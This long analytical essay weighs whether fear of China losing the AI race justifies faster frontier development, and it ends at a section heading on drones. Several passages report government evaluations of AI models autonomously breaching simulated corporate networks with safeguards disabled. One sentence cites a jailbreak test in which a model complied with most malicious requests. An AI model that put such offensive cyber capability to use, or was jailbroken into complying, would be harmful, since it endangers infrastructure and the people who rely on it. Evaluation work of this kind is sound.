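# Losing an AI race to a rival state: what it would mean, and whether it justifies faster frontier development

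## The AI race and what could be lost in it

The "AI race" is the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. When American officials and the heads of American AI companies argue against slowing down, they often say that China would pull ahead and that the results would be disastrous. China is close enough to make this a real concern. Its best models trail the best American ones by about six to seven months, according to ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

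"Losing" an AI race could mean that a hostile army becomes unbeatable, or that start-ups in São Paulo build their products on Chinese software. A government that feared only the second outcome would have little reason to take risks with safety to prevent it.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American companies at the frontier, and the Chinese companies close behind include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Training and running these models takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. The United States and China are much further apart in compute than in the capability of their models. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, puts American firms' share of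 the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' share at around 10 percent.

Some of that distance comes from export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival. The Biden administration placed such limits on China in October 2022 and again in 2023. President Donald Trump loosened them in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

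Chinese developers are short of chips, so they look for ways to improve their models that need less computing power. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chan (2026) calls these campaigns serious but adds that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Chinese companies also tend to publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most top American models are closed, and customers pay to use them.

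Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Writers do not clearly distinguish the two, and official American usage has added to the confusion since September 2026. International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits. So when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he would let no one "stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026), he meant AI in general, including chatbots.

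### How the race became an argument

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan immediately drew attention in American defence circles. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS were soon comparing the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article, and that technology companies used the comparison to their advantage. At a 2018 Senate hearing prompted by a privacy scandal, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese firms. Companies had an interest in using this argument against regulators, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it false.

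The US government took up the idea of an AI race in earnest in 2024. That October Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned that the United States risked "squandering" its lead unless it deployed AI faster for national security, as Foreign Affairs (2025) recounts. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump ordered his officials to sustain American "dominance" in AI. Many Americans called the success of DeepSeek's cheap and capable models that winter a "Sputnik moment". In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan with winning the race in its title.

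These people agreed about the race but favoured different policies. Sullivan wanted government agencies to use AI more. The commission wanted a crash programme to build AGI. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, notes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, invoked the need to win when he defended selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Because the same argument has been used to support all three policies, it needs to be examined more closely before it can justify any of them.

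On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions that 1,134 employees of AI companies had already asked the government, in a July letter, to build the means to pace development. Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's call. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help with the risks.

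Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that the President described the proposal as a plot in China's favour, while Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China. These accounts conflict over which country the proposal would help, and both could be wrong. The White House has since preferred voluntary measures. Six companies promised in early December to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a White House statement. Days earlier, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks.

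Amodei and Trump are closer than their quarrel suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down and also states that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Both men treat a Chinese lead as a disaster, but they differ over how much of its own lead the United States can safely give up. Neither their agreement nor their disagreement means much until someone specifies what the country is leading in.

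### A lead in what?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes this point against Amodei, though he accepts that the United States cannot just stop developing AI while China continues. He lists a dozen things a country could lead in, including benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, autonomous weapons, energy supply and the ability to fit AI into institutions. One country need not lead in all of them. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories, hospitals and vehicles.

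The size and duration of a lead matter as much as its subject. Bauschard's example of a lead worth fearing is a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure when American systems can neither detect the attack nor recover from it. China would also have a lead if one of its models topped a ranking in October after an American model topped it in September, but that need not change anyone's security. For a lead to be worth fearing, Bauschard asks that the difference in capability change what one side can do to the other, work outside a test, survive countermeasures and last beyond the next release.

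Few officials have offered anything so definite. Sullivan has written since leaving office that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China. Sacks did propose a test, under which the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American AI technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. This test can be checked, but it measures market share, and a country could pass it with the second-best models if they were cheap and easy to adapt.

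### Five races, and second place in each

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, offers the most useful division of the subject. Jim Mitre works at RAND, a research institute with a long history of defence work. Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the two countries and think the American position is "far more precarious" in the other four than in the one that gets the most attention.

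The race to innovate, with AGI as the prize, gets the most attention. The country in second place gets each new capability later. China is in second place now, and its experience gives some idea of what that means. Kahl considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting text, translating documents, writing routine code or answering customers. Chan finds a clear American lead at the hardest tasks. So far, being second has been an inconvenience. It would be much worse if the leader could do something irreversible in the months before its rival caught up.

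A country could win that race but still fall behind a rival in bringing AI into its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its military would then sort intelligence and make decisions more slowly than its opponent's, and field fewer or worse autonomous systems, even though the country's own companies had better models. Kahl and Mitre see this as a current danger for the United States. They describe slow procurement, agencies without early access to the newest models and a culture that resists change, and contrast this with China, where the state requires commercial firms to share technology with the military. Training the next model sooner seems unlikely to fix any of these American problems.

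Economic integration means getting AI into factories, logistics, health care and finance. The country in second place would see slower productivity growth and would lose sales to rivals with lower costs. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and some of its "dark factories" run day and night without workers. Chan thinks Beijing is putting its main effort here, and that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and services rather than AGI. He grants that American companies lead the world in autonomous driving and have some of the best robotics models, but expects them to struggle to match Chinese production. Kahl and Mitre add that the winner could also suffer, because a country that automates very quickly may face mass unemployment and unrest.

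In the race to supply the rest of the world, countries compete to control the chips, data centres, models and technical standards that others rely on. If a country lost, foreign governments and firms would use its rival's systems, and it would have less say in the rules. Some of this has started. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have overtaken downloads of American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Kahl and Mitre worry most about poorer countries, which American investors tend to pass over, and about China exporting surveillance and censorship along with its infrastructure. Downloads are weak evidence of dependence, though, because developers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and replace it later.

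The last of the five is the race to the bottom, in which competitors cut corners on safety to keep up with one another. Neither country should want to lead this race, and the more careful one might still suffer from the other's carelessness, since an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond anyone's control would not stop at a border. Because both countries stand to lose, Kahl and Mitre recommend narrow cooperation with China, starting with shared information about accidents and safety practices.

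Developing frontier AI faster directly affects the race to innovate. It may also help a little in the military, economic and global contests, through better products, and it probably makes the race to the bottom worse. Advocates of speed have a good reply, which is that a large enough lead in innovation would bring a lead in the other contests, because sufficiently advanced AI would design the weapons, run the factories and write the software. Whether that reply is right depends on what kind of race this is.

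### A finish line or a continuing rivalry

A country that falls behind in AI can catch up, as firms and states ordinarily do, unless the race has a finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that American strategy is based on the belief that AGI is such a finish line and that whoever reaches it first wins a permanent advantage. On this view, the only sensible course is to go as fast as possible and deny China the means to follow.

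*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning under the name "dominance doctrine". At some point, AI systems become able to do most of the research that produces better AI systems. From then on, a country's speed of progress depends on how good its best system is, so the leader improves faster, and a gap that once stayed at a few months grows without limit. The leader then uses its superior AI to build weapons and defences that no rival can withstand, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Each of these steps has to hold for the argument to work. The argument also assumes that the leader can keep control of the AI it has built, since otherwise it would not win by being first.

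They contrast this with the "replacement doctrine", a broad family of views in which AI takes over much human work without giving any one state the power to prevail over all the others. On these views, a country that is six months behind has worse tools for six months. That can be harmful, and enough such delays could add up to serious decline, but the country can copy or buy what it lacks, spend more and try again. Kahl expects something like this, with the United States and China each ahead in different parts of AI and neither decisively ahead overall. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, likewise think that the ability to deploy AI at scale will matter more than having the most powerful model.

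So far, the AI race looks like a continuing rivalry. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it, according to figures Chan cites. Qwen has also replaced Meta's Llama as the standard open model. These changes don't rule out a finish line, because people who believe in one are making a claim about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process is starting across the industry. Since AI has not yet taken over AI research, past turnover in chips and models is poor evidence about what would follow, though it is decent evidence about the next few years of ordinary competition.

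The effect of a delay depends on whether the race is a continuing rivalry or has a finish line. Suppose the United States leads by six months and slows down enough to lose two. In a continuing rivalry, its lead shrinks by two months, which it may later regain. If there is a finish line, it still crosses first, by four months, and has lost almost nothing, but a delay of eight months would have lost it the race. So even someone who believes in a finish line has no reason to count every lost month as a defeat. The outcome depends on whether the delay is longer than the lead, and on whether the lead is in whatever decides the race.

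Military, economic and political loss would each leave different traces in the two kinds of race:

| Kind of loss | What the loser would lack | What one would observe if there is a finish line | What one would observe if the rivalry continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | The power to deter or resist the leader | A gap in capability that widens with each generation of models; new weapons or cyberattacks that defeat the follower's defences, perhaps its nuclear forces too, before it can respond | Advantages in particular tools, such as drones or hacking, that last until countermeasures or copies arrive; forces that adopt AI quickly outperforming forces with better models |
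| Economic | Growth, productivity and markets | The leader's output pulling away year after year, while imitation and purchase fail to narrow the gap | Market shares that move in both directions; gains that follow the use of AI in factories and offices more closely than model rankings |
| Political | Influence over standards and rules, and freedom from a rival's pressure | One state setting terms for the rest, including whether they may build advanced AI at all | Countries that mix American and Chinese suppliers and switch when prices or conditions change; surveillance and censorship spreading where governments choose to buy them |

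## The case for keeping up speed at the frontier

The argument from "China is dangerous" to "American companies should develop frontier AI as fast as they can" depends on five premises, any of which could be false.

1. A Chinese lead in AI would do grave harm. This is wrong if a country some months behind could still defend itself, prosper and run its own affairs.
2. The lead that matters depends on having the best frontier models. Cases where a country with weaker models gained more power by using them better would count against this.
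3. Slowing down would forfeit the lead. It wouldn't if the delay were shorter than the lead, or if China slowed too because it copies much of its progress from American models.
4. The extra speed costs less than it protects. To refute this, one would have to show that hurrying adds more risk of disaster than it removes.
5. Nothing cheaper protects as well. One counterexample would be enough, such as chip controls that preserve the same lead without any hurry.

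If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The premises aren't really independent and the 80 percent is only an illustration, but the argument needs more than a slogan to support it.

The fourth premise depends on how much speed changes the odds, so the first premise doesn't settle it, although people often assume it does. Suppose full speed cuts the chance of a disastrous Chinese lead from 10 percent to 8 percent, and raises the chance of an equally disastrous accident from 5 percent to 8 percent. Then hurrying is a mistake, however terrible a Chinese victory would be. With other numbers it would be the right choice. So anyone defending acceleration has to address the size of both changes.

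### What officials said in September 2026

American officials mostly argue for the first premise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, and indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country. Bloomberg thought he was answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes. If so, he was defending construction at least as much as faster research.

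Bessent was more measured a week later before the House Financial Services Committee. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he said it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had AI. He described a framework, six months in the making, that would speed up innovation while keeping safeguards. He recommended keeping advanced chips away from rivals and developing more open American models. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports that he presented open models as a key part of the answer to Chinese firms, which he accused of distilling closed American ones. Neither recommendation requires anyone to train the next frontier model sooner. The call for open models also fits awkwardly with his complaint about distillation, because Chinese developers could download an American open-weight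 model as easily as anyone else.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closer to stating the third premise. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he rules out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", which he says would have serious consequences for every American family. But he also says of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This is odd, because a month of delay gives China the same month whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as China gets close, while a law is hard to repeal. That is a decent argument against badly designed laws, but making it means giving up the claim that slowing down in itself loses the race. Amodei had in any case asked for slower improvement, which is less than a moratorium.

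Trump has added little to his comments about winning, except to call critics of AI "negative forces", as Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings* reports.

The missing steps have to come from commentators. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would damage both, since it calls for inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, and nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. His objection about open models seems right, but he also points out that China already leads in them, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. If China can win that contest with models that trail the American frontier, the second premise is doubtful for at least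 this way of winning.

### What companies said, and what they wanted

Technology companies made this argument well before most officials did. In his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg spoke of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies. The investor Marc Andreessen later wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that Chinese global dominance was "the single greatest risk of AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". The ad included a link to a letter with a five-point plan.

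Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that integrates new technology fastest wins wars. The second claim is about adoption, so it could justify the Pentagon buying more software, which Scale AI sold, without justifying faster frontier development.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026) studied how the industry has used such claims in lobbying. One of the four described much of the study in Transformer, with evidence including advertisements, testimony, submissions to government, campaign websites and political donations. Judging by that account, they traced the argument from 2017 onwards and compared what each company said about China with what it was asking for at the time. This method can reveal a pattern in how companies used the argument, but not how often it changed the outcome of a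 vote or contract.

Companies with a stake in AI have repeatedly cited China when lobbying for policies that would benefit them. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the Chinese threat while its chief executive attacked state AI laws. Palantir and Scale AI used the threat to press for a bigger military AI budget, and both won large defence contracts in the same period, with Scale AI's worth $249 million. In its advice to the White House on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

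*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national security framing in Anthropic's and Google's submissions as in OpenAI's. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses congressional hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, identifies a related theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests by building AI. Companies can ask for favours more easily when their business is also seen as a national mission.

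Companies have drawn opposite conclusions from the race about selling American chips abroad. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, speaking at an event, called selling chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, replied that the most advanced chips should stay under control but that spreading American technology had value. Each position suits the company behind it, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips, while AMD and Nvidia would like to sell them.

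### What a speaker's interest can show

If a company would warn about China whether or not China was a threat, its warning is almost no evidence that China is one. A motive is at most a reason to disregard the speaker's word, which leaves the claim as likely as it was before they spoke. Nvidia would profit from looser export controls, but it could still be right about their effects.

A suspect motive also isn't enough to refute a claim, because one can be found for everyone in this debate. Amodei's call for a slowdown seems to go against his interest, since delay costs Anthropic sales, but Bessent told the House committee that large laboratories must not be allowed "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from smaller competitors. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes an analyst who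 thinks the safety talk covers for companies whose huge investments haven't produced an overwhelming advantage. Another analyst predicts that each firm wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. The lobbying study is open to the same suspicion, since Hashim edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

A motive doesn't show that the speaker is lying, either. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that members of Biden's team kept bringing up China in background conversations, and were blunter about it there than in public. People who repeat an argument when they have less to gain from it probably believe it, though they may still be trying to persuade the reporter, and the argument could be wrong even if they believe it.

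A speaker's motive is a reason to check what they say, and specific claims are the best place to start. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's wish for funding would not by itself count against his claim, but the official's conclusion does. People can also check Wang's figure for Chinese spending by comparing budgets, but they cannot check "Whoever wins AI wins" until somebody says what winning means.

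### The version for people who fear AI

Many people who worry about losing control of AI still want to keep developing it at the frontier. In 2021, for example, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which became one of the leading developers of the technology they worried about.

The case has two independent parts. The first is about companies. If the most careful laboratory drops out, the less careful ones will continue. By staying in front, it can study the newest models, show that safety measures are affordable and persuade governments to listen. This depends on other companies copying its caution more than its speed. One could check by looking at which safety practices its competitors adopt and how quickly they respond to each of its releases with their own.

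The other part of the case is that a lead gives a country time. If American companies are two years ahead when AI becomes truly dangerous, they can stop for six months to make a system safe and still be ahead, which they couldn't do with a two-month lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Amodei also have a political reason, since both think a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI before authoritarian states do.

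I find the point about time the strongest argument for speed, but it works only if whoever is ahead eventually slows down and uses the lead to be more careful. A government that treats each lost month as a defeat will never do that.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, sets out this position in detail. The company expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year.

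In the good scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Democracies use that lead to write the rules for AI, and the United States has the leverage to get China to cooperate on AI governance.

In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than America does, in both its economy and its armed forces, and Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, using older chips and cheap models that are good enough for most customers, and Beijing gains influence over those markets.

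Anthropic's bad scenario leaves American models roughly where the company estimates they are now, "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but China never leads in models in the scenario. So the paper is more about America failing to extend its lead than about losing it, and it offers little support for the first premise to anyone who doubts that a narrow American lead would be harmful.

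Anthropic gives three reasons to fear a Chinese lead in AI. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI could remove that limit. AI could also let armies field new capabilities "in weeks, not years". And if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure.

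The safety-minded case for speed also rests on the claim that a close race makes everyone less careful, because companies feel pressure to release models early and governments hesitate to regulate. Its supporters already worry about Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards, but the safety-minded case depends on a bigger American lead making American companies more careful, and the figures are poor evidence for that.

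### A faster leader or a slower rival?

Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against distillation, including a law making clear that the practice is illegal and more information sharing between American laboratories and the government. Finally, it wants the government to promote exports of American AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic calls for democracies to adopt AI faster.

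The first two requests would slow China down, and the others would spread American AI more widely. Anthropic isn't asking American companies to develop frontier models faster than they do now, or to slow down.

This matters for the fifth premise. Anthropic attributes the American lead mainly to compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. If Anthropic is right that such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, they would add more to the lead than a moderate slowdown would take away. A country 18 months ahead could give up six months and still be further ahead than the United States is today. If the controls work as well as Anthropic hopes, the paper contains one of the better arguments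 against hurrying, even though many would read it as a call to win the race.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts much of this. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists seven assumptions that he thinks Anthropic asserts without support, and compares them to religious dogma. He notes that Amodei, in a similar essay in January 2025, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. He argues from the history of earlier technologies that armies and economies will take far longer than weeks to absorb AI. He also rejects the choice between an American and a Chinese AI system, since companies mix the two. For example, the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company.

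Ding is most convincing about the two scenarios. Many political outcomes are possible if China keeps pace in AI, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the spread of Chinese models would make a democracy repressive. He is less convincing about timing. A forecast that slips by a year or so is a minor error, and his main response to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development is a story about a small OpenAI team that had to spend its Fridays cleaning up bad AI-written code. He also grants "some validity" to the Mythos example, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige a laboratory to tell the government first. The charge of dogma doesn't really fit the material on compute, where Anthropic offers figures that others can check.

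On safety, Ding cites a model of technology races by Armstrong and colleagues. When teams in the model know only their own progress, adding another team makes the race more dangerous if capability matters little, but safer if it matters a great deal. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. He adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder, a drawback he wants Anthropic to acknowledge.

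### When the competitor is next door

Anthropic had already made its safety rules depend partly on competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which states what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

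There is a sensible reason for such a condition. If Anthropic stopped alone and a less careful company overtook it, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. But if every leading company follows the same rule and they are close together, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all of them believe their safeguards are inadequate and would gladly stop together. The obligation to pause therefore holds when a company can stop at little disadvantage but disappears when the race is closest, which is also when Anthropic itself expects companies to take the least care.

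The competitor could also be American. Anthropic's closest rivals include OpenAI and Google, and a company that is half a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, or behind it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Amadori and colleagues include the view that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

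If that is right, competition with China explains only part of the speed that officials use it to justify. Without China, investors would still want returns, and OpenAI would still want to beat Anthropic. An agreement among American companies could relieve that pressure without changing their ranking. But it could not stop China from using the slowdown to catch up, which Amodei, as Qi reports, has called the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal.

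## Military loss: whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear power

Bessent implied that a country behind in AI could not defend itself, which is the most serious version of the first premise. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Bauschard objects that Amodei does not explain how a better model would lead to an army's defeat.

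An AI model can find flaws in software, sift intelligence, coordinate machines and suggest designs for weapons. A state still has to supply the sensors, munitions, factories and trained crews, and its opponent reacts in the meantime. A six-month lead may therefore be ample for a cyberattack, which requires little of this, but useless for a new class of missile, which requires a great deal.

"Defeat" can also mean very different outcomes. The United States could lose a war over Taiwan and remain a rich, independent country. Conquering it or dictating its government would be much harder, because an enemy would have to overcome the country's nuclear deterrent.

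### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs little more than the model, computers to run it on, a way to reach the target's network, and people who know which systems are worth attacking. It is also the best-measured route to military power, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can attack simulated company networks.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network that no earlier model had solved.

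Both networks were small and undefended, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had broken through in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

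AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, the models of a country six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's could. The estimate is uncertain for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more.

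China's published models are about that far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as a model released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

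These figures predate any attempt to match Mythos Preview with an open-weight model, and AISI warned that they did not predict how such an attempt would go. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. A gap that sounds small in months can therefore be large in practice, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy. However, these tests cover only models that Chinese companies publish, and the Chinese state could have a better one.

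### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test. This matters for judging what criminals could do with a public chatbot, but much less for war, because a government attacking with its own model would also remove them. It matters more that no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them, though Zero Energy did run automated protection software. Help Net Security lists other weaknesses: a Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the network had no cloud services or real users, and a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines already inside the network.

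Some of the omissions may make the results understate what AI can do. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

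Disabling an air-defence battery is still much harder than capturing a company's Windows network. In war the attacker has to get in beforehand, stay hidden and make the damage last as long as the operation that depends on it. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with RAND, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon expects that an attack on command and communications would have only temporary effects, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with physical force. An AI that could find every intruder in its owner's networks while shutting down the enemy's networks would greatly help a conventional attack for a short time, but Fearon does not know whether such an AI is realistic.

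He adds that good hacking makes every commander less sure that his own equipment will work, which could discourage both sides from starting anything complicated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, that a state enters a confrontation without realising an enemy has already compromised its systems. Both effects are plausible, since the threat of hacking restrains only commanders who doubt their equipment.

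Most of the countermeasures are familiar. Haigh recommends repairing flaws within hours instead of days, taking old systems offline and practising recovery, and Fearon recommends backup communications. The country with the best model can also look for flaws in its own systems first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If China had built such a model first, as in Anthropic's example, American defenders would have spent some months looking for flaws with weaker tools, which is the clearest case of a short lag doing military harm.

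### Intelligence, command and targeting

AI can help an army read more satellite images and intercepted messages, pick targets faster and pass on orders faster. To use AI this way, an army needs satellites and other sensors to collect data, secure links to carry the data, missiles to strike the targets, and officers who know when to trust the AI. A country that already has all of these could gain from a better model within months, while others would first have to acquire what they lack.

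Fearon considers cyber and better targeting of ordinary missiles the two applications of AI most worth thinking about. His example of better targeting is a Chinese attempt to knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so China would be improving an existing capability, which is quicker than creating a new one.

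The defender can use decoys and put its missiles on submarines, trucks and bombers that keep moving. Such a force takes time to build, and Fearon concedes that this delay could matter. There are also limits to what an AI can predict. If a general privately flips a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no computer can predict the choice before the order goes out.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt software. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, expects procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control to delay the use of AI, though he thinks competition will weaken these obstacles. If an army takes two years to approve a new system, a six-month lead in AI models gives it little advantage.

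### Drones and new weapons

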